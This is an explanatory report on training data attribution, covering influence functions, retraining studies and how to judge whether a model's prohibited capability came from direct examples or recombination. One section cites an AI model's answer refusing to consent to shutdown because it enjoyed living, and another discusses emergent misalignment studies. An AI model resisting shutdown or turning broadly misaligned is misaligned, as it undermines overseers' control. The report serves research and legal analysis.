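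### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert as a matrix. The approach that takes the least compute leaves H out and scores each training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradient similarity. It ignores how strongly the training data constrain each weight, so it can credit an example for a weight change that would not have happened.

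EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps a simplified H that treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a trillion Hessian entries, but EK-FAC stores only about 3 million numbers for it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights but left out the attention layers, which pass information between words.

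The method also needs a gradient for every training item. Computing them all costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would have to repeat the work for every output studied. One remedy they tried was to score only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This saves a lot of computation, but it misses sequences that are related in meaning but not in wording, as component material often would be. The other remedy was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

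TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients. Because the table doesn't depend on the query, the developer can compute each training item's short gradient once and reuse it for every later query.

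*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with TrackStar, a method that processes each gradient in four steps. First, it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few weights with usually large gradients don't dominate. Second, it randomly projects the result down to 65,536 numbers. Third, it applies a curvature correction that also reduces the effect of whatever all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length. The score is the similarity between the processed gradients of the query and the training passage. Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights, and the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

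The last step, scaling gradients to equal size, matters because long passages have large gradients and would otherwise rank near the top for almost any query. Chang and colleagues tested this on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. With a bare comparison of gradients, a sentence stating the queried fact appeared in the top ten for 11% of the facts, and equal scaling raised this to 36%. The figure for TRAK, which lacks that step and uses a different kind of gradient, was 0.1%, although its results were respectable in a test with only 300 distracting sentences per fact.

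But equal scaling also means that the score measures how specifically an item points towards the behaviour and no longer estimates how much the output would change. In the one-weight example, every training point would score exactly +1 or −1. A lawyer or regulator cannot use a TrackStar score to determine how much of a capability came from certain files.

### Following the training run

All these methods use the finished weights, so they cannot take into account when an item appeared in training. This is a serious gap if the direct examples appeared early in pretraining and the developer then fine-tuned the model on something else. The alternative, unrolling, traces an item's effect through every later training step. Exact unrolling normally requires storing every intermediate state of the model. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and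 colleagues, 2024), the largest network on which anyone had done this by then had about 300,000 weights.

SOURCE, the researchers' own method, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. If an early item shifts the weights slightly, then over a later segment of K steps with learning rate η (the size of each step), the shift in a direction with curvature σ is multiplied by exp(−ηKσ). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, about 90% of the shift remains where the curvature is 0.01, and almost none where it is 1. Early exposure can therefore have a lasting effect on the weights that later data do not constrain. SOURCE requires only a handful of saved copies of the model. It takes the compute of one EK-FAC calculation multiplied by the number of copies, and the researchers used six.

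*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, trains the model, then works backwards from the last step, adding up how each training item's weight affected the final output through each step. It recomputes most intermediate states as needed, so a run of T steps takes about T + T log T steps of computation and storage for only about log T states. In practice, each output studied takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Sindlinger and colleagues left both SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because the methods scale poorly to many queries.

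Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion weights. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model. Conventional methods also predict what a newly trained model would do on average, whereas MAGIC makes predictions about a specific model, which is usually what a dispute over one released model requires.

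The method requires that the developer can repeat the training run exactly and that small changes in the data produce proportionate changes in the result. Many standard ways of training do not guarantee the second condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe.

Even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation. Applied to the one-weight example, MAGIC would give the same 1.444 once training had converged. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single calculation of this kind gives predictions for every possible subset of the data by adding up the scores of the subset's members. That works well for a random 1% of the data, since 99% of any category remains. But removing every direct example corresponds to the case of the 99 identical points, and MAGIC's accuracy already declined when Ilyas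 and Engstrom removed a random 20%.

### Choosing the behaviour

The formula works for any behaviour f that changes smoothly with the weights, and the choice of f can alter the ranking of training items as much as the choice of method. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a single output. This is simple, but it covers everything in the output, including grammar, format and passing remarks, so a training item can score highly because it resembles those incidental parts.

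A contrast between two outputs removes much of this. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how language models learn grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule. They could not use accuracy as the behaviour, since it jumps between right and wrong and so has no useful gradient. Instead they took the margin

m = log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence)

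and turned it into a loss, −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss gives most weight to pairs on which the model is unsure, and they averaged it over several hundred pairs for each rule. Whatever the two sentences share largely cancels out. For dangerous knowledge, an analyst could similarly compare the right answer to a technical question with one that is wrong in a single detail.

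Both approaches depend on particular strings of words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept inside the model instead. A model represents its input at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction v in those numbers that corresponds to a trait or topic. The behaviour f then becomes the strength of that concept on input x, f = v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activations on x. The rest of the formula stays the same.

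In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The usual score, based on the loss for that answer, pointed to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and dining. The concept score, which used a direction for "evil", pointed to clusters about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

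Kowal and colleagues also checked the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad (flawed medical advice, for instance), removed each method's top-ranked items, and fine-tuned again. Removing the concept score's top-ranked items reduced the bad behaviour most. On the same data, the two kinds of score mostly correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used gradients and the same approximation to H. Two experts using influence functions on the same model could therefore give a court quite different lists of files.

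Concept scores take as long to compute as ordinary influence scores, about 20 minutes for 1,000 training items. A shortcut that skips the gradients and measures how strongly each item activates the concept took 57 seconds. It gave the best results on a collection of real conversations, but sometimes failed completely when the training data were unlike the test questions. It doesn't estimate the effect of removing an item from the training data, so it is closer to a classifier than to an influence function.

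*Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes a similar change for image models. It measures a training picture's effect on the probability that generated images contain a given concept. Earlier methods scored the picture's effect on a whole generated image, so a picture could rank highly for having the same background.

### The ranking that each explanation predicts

If a capability comes from memorized exposure, direct examples of it should be far more common at the top of the influence ranking than in the training data as a whole. If it comes from recombination, the top should consist mainly of examples that each show one component concept, and the influence scores should decline slowly over a very large number of them.

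Neither pattern is conclusive. The score is linear in the behaviour's gradient, so if a model represents a prohibited concept as the sum of two component directions, v₁ + v₂, an item's score is its score for v₁ plus its score for v₂. A direct example shows both components, so it may receive both scores and can then outrank every harmless item, even if the model would have had the capability without it. Direct examples at the top of the ranking are therefore good evidence that they contributed to the capability, but weaker evidence that the capability depended on them.

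Influence scores can also make memorized exposure look like recombination. In the case of the 99 identical points, the capability depended entirely on the direct examples, yet each one's score was almost zero. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with very common facts, which a model learns early and which then leave little gradient at the end of training. A widely spread ranking doesn't have to mean recombination either. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept, but a category with thousands of interchangeable direct examples would probably give the same result.

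A ranking also covers only the items that someone scored. Sindlinger and colleagues, like others, saved computation by scoring a sample of 5 million sentences. If direct examples were as rare as the suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a random sample of that size would contain about three of them, so component material would make up almost all of the top thousand however influential the direct examples were. An analyst with a list of suspected direct examples can avoid this by adding all of them to the sample, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with the sentences that stated each fact they were testing.

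## Do influence scores separate direct examples from indirect evidence?

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran the first search of a large language model's pretraining data for texts that made the model's answers more likely. They used answers from an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant and found hardly any near-copies of them. In one answer, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top-ranked text was a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave its spaceship's computer, Hal, which seems lonely. The next was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts shared little with the answer except phrases such as "continue existing", which came from a report on Israeli coalition politics.

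The man in the desert is not a machine, so his story is indirect evidence for the assistant's answer. The scene with Hal could count as a direct example, depending on whether the category is "machines that refuse to be shut down" or, more loosely, "machines with feelings about being left". Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating such texts at a high level of abstraction. However, they computed the scores on smaller models that had not been fine-tuned, so the scores help explain how a model could come to give such an answer, but not why this assistant gave it.

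The researchers also checked that their method could detect copying. They chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The top 100 texts for each passage all contained it almost word for word, so the lack of near-copies for the shutdown answer is fairly good evidence that the assistant was not reciting. The size of the scores would have been a poor guide to copying, though. The top text for the *Anna Karenina* line scored 0.009, meaning one more copy would make the line less than 1% more likely, because the model already predicted it well.

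Direct examples can also score low because of their word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored sentences stating it. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, while those that began with the name had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first sentences made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. A document that names a compound and then describes its use might therefore rank low for a question that describes the use and asks for the compound.

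### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares answers that a model must have read somewhere with answers it could work out. Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions involving simple arithmetic or algebra. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

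For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer, compared with only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. On the reasoning questions, the models instead drew on documents that showed how to do the calculation. When the larger model had to find the slope of a line, the top 100 documents always included one that gave the method in code or mathematics. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the model relied on largely different documents for most factual questions.

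This is roughly the contrast one would hope to see between memorized exposure and recombination. But the factual results also show that direct examples are often missing from the top-ranked documents. Nobody can deduce the year a particular library opened, yet for 70% of the factual questions, none of the larger model's top 500 documents contained the answer. These misses don't necessarily mean the ranking failed, because Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, the larger model's questions were more obscure, and they deliberately included as many questions that the models got wrong as right.

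The researchers also acknowledge another possible explanation for the reasoning results, which is that the models might rely on rare documents the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank in the top 500. The argument is reasonable, although they found a complete answer for only one of the 20 questions.

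Individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, but for the larger model the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning. This contradicts the expectation that influence spreads more evenly under recombination. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents, but they say the result could also be noise. Either way, the concentration of influence does not reliably distinguish recombination from memorized exposure.

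Chang and colleagues scored all of their model's pretraining data, so sampling cannot explain their results. They compared TrackStar, their influence method, with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11%, and BM25's raised it by 0.83%.

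In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose (0.52% against 0.90%). Some of TrackStar's choices supported a good guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. Others were connected to the answer in two steps, such as a passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam when the question was about his native language. A few were plainly irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top result for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

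A keyword search is therefore better for finding direct examples, at least when they share words with the question, while the influence method is better for finding examples that would still change the finished model. The original statements of a fact can get low influence scores even if the model learned the fact from them, because a fact the model has learned thoroughly leaves little gradient.

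### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues used retraining to test whether highly ranked indirect evidence matters. In October 2026 they reported on 15 rules of English grammar. One rule allows "There aren't many lights darkening" but not "There aren't all lights darkening". They trained five language models, each with 67 million weights, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their random starting weights.

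For each rule, hand-written filters marked the sentences containing the construction as direct examples. The researchers ranked every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They set aside the direct examples and used the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. They then trained new models without those sentences, keeping the same starting weights and data order, and tested them on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

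Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 rules in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one rule reduced accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less, so the influential sentences were not simply those that shared words with the test.

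Many sentences in the indirect evidence shared only part of the construction. One rule concerns sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", where "herself" would be wrong. The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the matching pronoun but no clause like "that thought about Alice". Where the researchers could measure them, such partial matches were a median of 4.7 times as common in the indirect evidence as in the random sentences. One would expect this if the models assemble a construction from simpler ones.

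The ranking with the direct examples left in seems to support this further. Direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any rule, and their median share was 5.7%. These shares are low partly because the corpus had fewer than 60,000 direct examples for ten of the 15 rules, so they could not have filled the list. One rule, about words such as "ever" after "only", had about 2,200. Direct examples made up 1% of the list for that rule, and would have made up less than 4% even if all of them had been on it.

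The share also depends heavily on the length of the list. For the rule about "there", direct examples made up about 1.2% of the corpus and had these shares of the ranking:

| Most influential sentences | Share that were direct examples |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | 90.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 60.9% |
| Top 10,000 | 31.1% |
| Top 60,000 | 14.9% |

A plaintiff and a developer could accurately cite the first and last rows, respectively, to support opposite conclusions. The 34.1% figure partly reflects how common that rule's direct examples were in the whole corpus. They made up 18.3% of it, so they were less than twice as common in the list as elsewhere.

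Some of the evidence counted as indirect would ordinarily be called direct. For three of the rules, the filters recognized a construction only if it used words on a fixed list. The phrase "those products" follows the rule that "those" takes a plural noun, but it counted as indirect because "products" was not on the list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so they do not know how often the filters missed direct examples.

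Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples for the five rules that had enough of them, and this hurt the models less than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison isn't fair, because they chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, and left between 13% and 87% of the direct examples in the data. In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed all the direct examples they could find and generally saw only modest effects, which is better evidence that the models could learn the rules without them. Dai and colleagues then identified indirect sentences that may have taken their place.

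### When the model did need the direct examples

It would help to know what a ranking looks like when a capability depends on direct examples. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tried to create such cases. They split the training data into sentences with and without a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained one model on all the data and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, and checked whether that model's influence scores identified the sentences with the property.

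The removal largely worked for grammar. With the two largest training sets, of 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, it reduced accuracy to about chance on three of the four constructions. It had much less effect on facts. For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model trained on Wikipedia with those sentences included knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and a model trained without them still knew all but 261 of these.

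For the questions that passed the check, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten had the property. They compared three ways of calculating influence: GradSim (which ignores curvature), TrackStar, and K-FAC (a slightly simpler relative of EK-FAC). K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest.

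| Property | Example | Share of top ten with the property (best result) | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
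| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search scored low on facts partly because of how the test was designed. The test subtracted the score for a wrong answer, which canceled the words that both answers share, so the search mostly looked for the name of the correct answer. Keyword search did much better when it used the correct statement alone, which fits the earlier result from Chang and colleagues.

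Most of the other sentences in the top ten were relevant to grammar. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. So even when removing the sentences that linked a fact's entities made a model lose the fact, most of the top-ranked sentences did not link them.

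This experiment doesn't test recombination. Its design assumes that specific training items carry the property. Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions where this seemed plausible, and acknowledge that no filter can fully isolate a property that a model acquires by combining other things. The check excluded any question that the second model could still answer, so the test left out the 400 surviving facts, which are where recombination would show up. Some of these facts may have survived because the filter missed an alias, or because the model guessed well from names and frequencies, and the study does not separate these possibilities.

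The rankings for the construction with "there" contained the most direct examples of any in the experiment, but this was also the only construction on which accuracy stayed above chance after the researchers removed the direct examples from the largest training sets. They suspect that their filter missed some sentences, and they note that the construction is easy to learn. If it is also easy to learn from other sentences, direct examples can dominate a ranking even when the model could learn the construction mostly without them.

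### Harmful outputs

Studies of harmful behaviour mostly score fine-tuning data, where there are few enough examples to score them all and retrain the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, many on other subjects, and had a second model grade the answers, about 45% of which were misaligned.

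Next they removed a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned again, repeating each test 12 times with different random choices. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate.

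In another test, half the examples gave good advice. WildGuard separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while influence scores reached 0.9171. But Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores were better for choosing which examples to remove. As with facts, the clearest examples of a category are not always the ones that contribute most to the behaviour.

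However, training on only the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model, so a low score did not mean an example was harmless. Removing the most influential fifth left most of the misbehaviour in place, because the model could learn much the same thing from the remaining examples, so the developer would have been wrong to claim that deleting the top-ranked examples had removed the cause.

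The experiment also concerns a tendency more than a capability. One explanation that Paulo and colleagues cite is that fine-tuning strengthens harmful personas the model learned in pretraining. If so, scores for the 5,900 examples can show what brought the behaviour out but not where the model first acquired it. The same limit would apply if a user fine-tuned a released image model on a few illegal pictures.

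Much higher success rates come from easier tests. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a model on them all. Its method used the model's internal representations to find the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision. But those examples made up 5% of the data and looked nothing like the rest. The test also assumed they were the influential ones and did not remove them to check causation, so it measured only retrieval.

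An earlier and broader test by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that changing a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour. The retraining results of Dai and of Paulo make it hard to dismiss influence functions entirely, but they validate large groups of highly ranked items, not the score of any single file.

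### Reading a ranking in a dispute

Suppose an expert ranks an image generator's training data by influence on a prohibited output, and nearly all of the top 100 items are direct examples. Those examples very probably contributed to the output, but the construction with "there" illustrates why the model might have produced it without them.

A ranking with no direct examples at the top does not prove recombination. Sindlinger and colleagues found few direct examples in many rankings, even for questions that a model could not answer without them. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often such a ranking occurs when the capability would persist without direct examples, and their experiment excluded those cases. Such a ranking is more persuasive evidence against word-for-word copying, provided that the expert scored all the data and showed that the method finds copies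 when they exist, as Grosse and colleagues did with famous quotations.

The length of the list matters as much for images as for grammar. Suppose direct examples are as rare as the suspected images in LAION-5B. If 30 of them appeared in the top 60,000, they would make up only 0.05% of the list but would be about 900 times as common there as in the whole dataset. An expert should therefore report both the share of direct examples in the list and how much more common they are there than in the data, at several list lengths.

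Each side could also pick a method that gives a convenient answer. For reflexive pronouns, keyword search returned only direct examples, while the best influence method returned mostly other sentences. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports the claim they want to make and ignore negative results from others. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the parties to agree on the method, the behaviour to score and the length of the list before anyone runs the calculation.

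## What does retraining without the examples prove?

Removal retraining is the most direct test of whether a capability depended on direct examples. The developer removes every direct example it can find from the original training data, trains a new model from scratch with the same design and settings, and gives the new and original models the same prompts. This measures the behaviour of a real second model, so it avoids the approximations that weaken influence functions. However, retraining is expensive, and a single comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion even when done correctly.

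The model may have had two sources to learn from, and the comparison removes only one of them. A factorial design varies both independently, so it needs four models. Let r(d, c) be the rate at which a model produces the prohibited content on a fixed set of prompts, averaged over repeated training runs. Here d is 1 if the training data include the direct examples and 0 if they don't. In the same way, c records whether the data include the separate component material, meaning harmless items that each show only one of the component concepts. Then

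exposure effect = r(1,1) − r(0,1)

residual rate = r(0,1).

The exposure effect is how much the direct examples added to what the model could do without them. The residual rate is the rate that would remain after perfect filtering.

### When either source is enough

Suppose that the four models give these rates, which are invented for illustration:

| Training data | Prohibited outputs |
|---|---|
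| Everything, r(1,1) | 30% |
| No direct examples, r(0,1) | 28% |
| No separate component material, r(1,0) | 27% |
| Neither, r(0,0) | 2% |

Removing the direct examples lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, removing the component material lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 28. Each source is nearly sufficient alone, so removing one makes little difference while the other remains. The effect of exposure to the direct examples is 2 points when the component material is present and 25 points when it is absent. Someone who removed only one source at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

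The interaction measures this dependence:

r(1,1) − r(0,1) − r(1,0) + r(0,0) = 30 − 28 − 27 + 2 = −23 points.

A strongly negative interaction means that the sources can replace each other. If the model needed both, the rate might be 30% with both sources, 3% or 4% with one removed, and 2% with both removed, giving an interaction of +25 points. Removing either source alone would then eliminate most of the rate, and the two drops of 27 and 26 points would add up to 53, more than the original 30.

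A developer could truthfully say, based on the rates in the table, that its model would have produced the content almost as often without the direct examples. That doesn't show the model learned nothing from them, because the model in the third row reached 27% with hardly anything else to learn from. There is also no single correct answer to how much of the 30% came from each source. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages each source's effect with and without the other. It gives the direct examples 13.5 points and the components 14.5. This is a reasonable convention, but a court or regulator would have to choose to adopt it.

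The fourth model also tests whether something other than the two sources explains the capability, which single removals leave unclear. If r(0,0) had been 26% instead of 2%, neither source would explain the capability, and the developer should look for a leak or another source, such as a ready-made text encoder.

When the forbidden capability is producing sexual images of children, a developer can lawfully train only the two models without direct examples. These models could show that recombination is sufficient, but not how much direct examples would have added.

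### Removing some examples or all of them

An experiment in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why a developer has to remove the direct examples as a group. The researchers trained pairs of image models on photographs of faces. The two models in each pair shared no training photographs but generated pictures from the same random noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced pictures from their own training sets. With 1,000 each, they produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the pictures in either set.

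This result is strong evidence against copying, since replacing every photograph in the training set barely changes the output. But both sets contain only faces, so each model had 100,000 direct examples of the category "face". A developer who removed half of the direct examples of a prohibited category and found no change would learn only that the other half was enough. The photographs were also small and all of one kind, so a more varied category would probably need more examples.

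### What can still reach the filtered model

Direct examples that slip past the filter raise the residual rate and shrink the exposure effect, making memorized exposure look like recombination. A filter with 94% recall leaves 6% of the direct examples in the data, and these may preserve more than 6% of the full set's effect. In a curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted to their results, a training set with 1.2% unsafe images shows half of the largest possible effect. A developer can check for leakage by filtering more strictly and retraining. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%.

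The developer should also estimate how much forbidden material got through the filter. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on photographs to find out whether it could later learn an artist's style from a few paintings. After filtering out artwork, they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found artwork in 71, mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. They found no paintings in the sample, but by the rule of three, the full set of 9.1 million images could still have contained up to about 2,700.

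A pretrained component may have learned from unfiltered data, so Ren and colleagues trained both the autoencoder and the denoising network from scratch. For the text encoder, they used BERT, which learned only from text, instead of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. BERT may have associations with the word "cubism", but it has never processed a cubist painting. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, also trained their own autoencoder for some experiments, because Stable Diffusion's might have learned from the same pictures as the models they were testing.

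If retraining a part is too expensive, the developer can swap it for others and see whether the residual rate changes, as Friedrich and colleagues did with their text encoder. They also used ready-made image networks to guide the training, a source of the same kind that is easy to overlook.

Synthetic training data can pass on what another model learned from direct examples. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) warns that AI-generated artworks "can and do leak human-made art styles" from the generator's training data. A filter might find nothing prohibited in such pictures, because each one is harmless. One can control for this by retraining on data that no model produced. Friedrich and colleagues first trained mostly on pictures from other generators. When they used filtered photographs from the web instead, unsafe outputs rose to 23.1%. The generated pictures were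 therefore probably not the main source of the capability, although another model had written the photographs' captions.

### Differences that the examples did not cause

Two models trained on identical data can still behave differently, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. If the standard deviation between runs is s and the developer trains k models on each dataset, then

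standard error of the exposure effect = s √(2/k).

If s is 1 point, the standard error with one model per dataset is 1.4 points, so the 2-point effect in the table could easily be chance. With eight models per dataset, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the effect would be clear. The interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is larger, at 2s/√k, and it needs more runs for the same precision. Testing each model on more prompts doesn't help here, because it only measures the same few models more precisely.

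Friedrich and colleagues repeated three of their training runs with a second random seed. The final rates differed by at most 0.4 points, so their main results are unlikely to be due to chance. But a quarter of the way through training, the two models trained on the unfiltered data had differed by about 5 points. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore be measuring mostly noise.

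Removing items also changes the rest of the training set, because either the developer adds new items or the model goes through the remaining ones more often. In the factorial design, removing the component material makes the direct examples a larger share of what remains, which can raise unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into sets of different sizes, the unsafe output was 20.6% with a set of 7.94 million and 26.2% with a set of 1 million. The developer should therefore replace the removed items with unrelated harmless ones, so that the total size and the share of direct examples stay the same.

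Removing direct examples also takes away some evidence about the components. One remedy is to replace each direct example with harmless items that show the components separately. Training a comparison model with an equally large random set of items removed also helps, as Dai and colleagues did in their grammar study. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford replaced the removed picture with a black image and kept the starting weights and data order the same, so almost nothing else changed.

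Sindlinger and colleagues found that filtering the training data sometimes helped a model with facts it had previously got wrong. They suggest, for example, that removing Warsaw from the data stopped it from competing with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. An average over many questions can hide such gains and losses.

A filtered model may also fail at a prohibited task because it has become worse at everything. All the models that Friedrich and colleagues tested early in training produced only visual noise, which the classifier never judged unsafe, so their residual rate was zero. Mistaking this general weakness for an effect of filtering makes the capability look more dependent on the direct examples than it was. The control is to test both the filtered and unfiltered models on harmless tasks close to the prohibited one, including each component concept alone.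 Friedrich and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two on standard measures of picture quality and fit to the prompt.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. If the prompts used for it are too mild, every model will seem safe and the effect of exposure won't show. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures in Friedrich and colleagues' study were unsafe, whatever the training data. With prompts written to provoke unsafe pictures, the rate was 18.3% for the filtered model and 29.2% for the model with the largest share of unsafe training images. The developer therefore needs to use the same provocative prompts on every model. Each prompt also needs to be tried repeatedly, because results vary between attempts. When the filtered model was given 256 prompts 16 times each, 40% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture on some attempts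 but not on others.

Fine-tuning is a stronger way to elicit a capability than prompting, but it can change what the test measures. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their photograph-only model on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a comparison of style, 76% of participants preferred its pictures to those an early version of Stable Diffusion produced when given the artist's name. The paintings were direct examples, so the result shows how easily someone can add the capability, not that the original model already had it. To measure the residual rate, a developer should fine-tune only on harmless material and report the result separately from the rate for prompts alone.

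### Cheaper substitutes

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model several times for each of four datasets, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of items in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used the form

predicted output = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the items i in the training set,

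where θᵢ is the contribution of item i. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of a collection of 50,000 small photographs, and fitted the θ values to the results. The predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of models that they actually trained on them. The method also revealed how fragile many classifications were. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen photographs was enough to make the classifier wrong.

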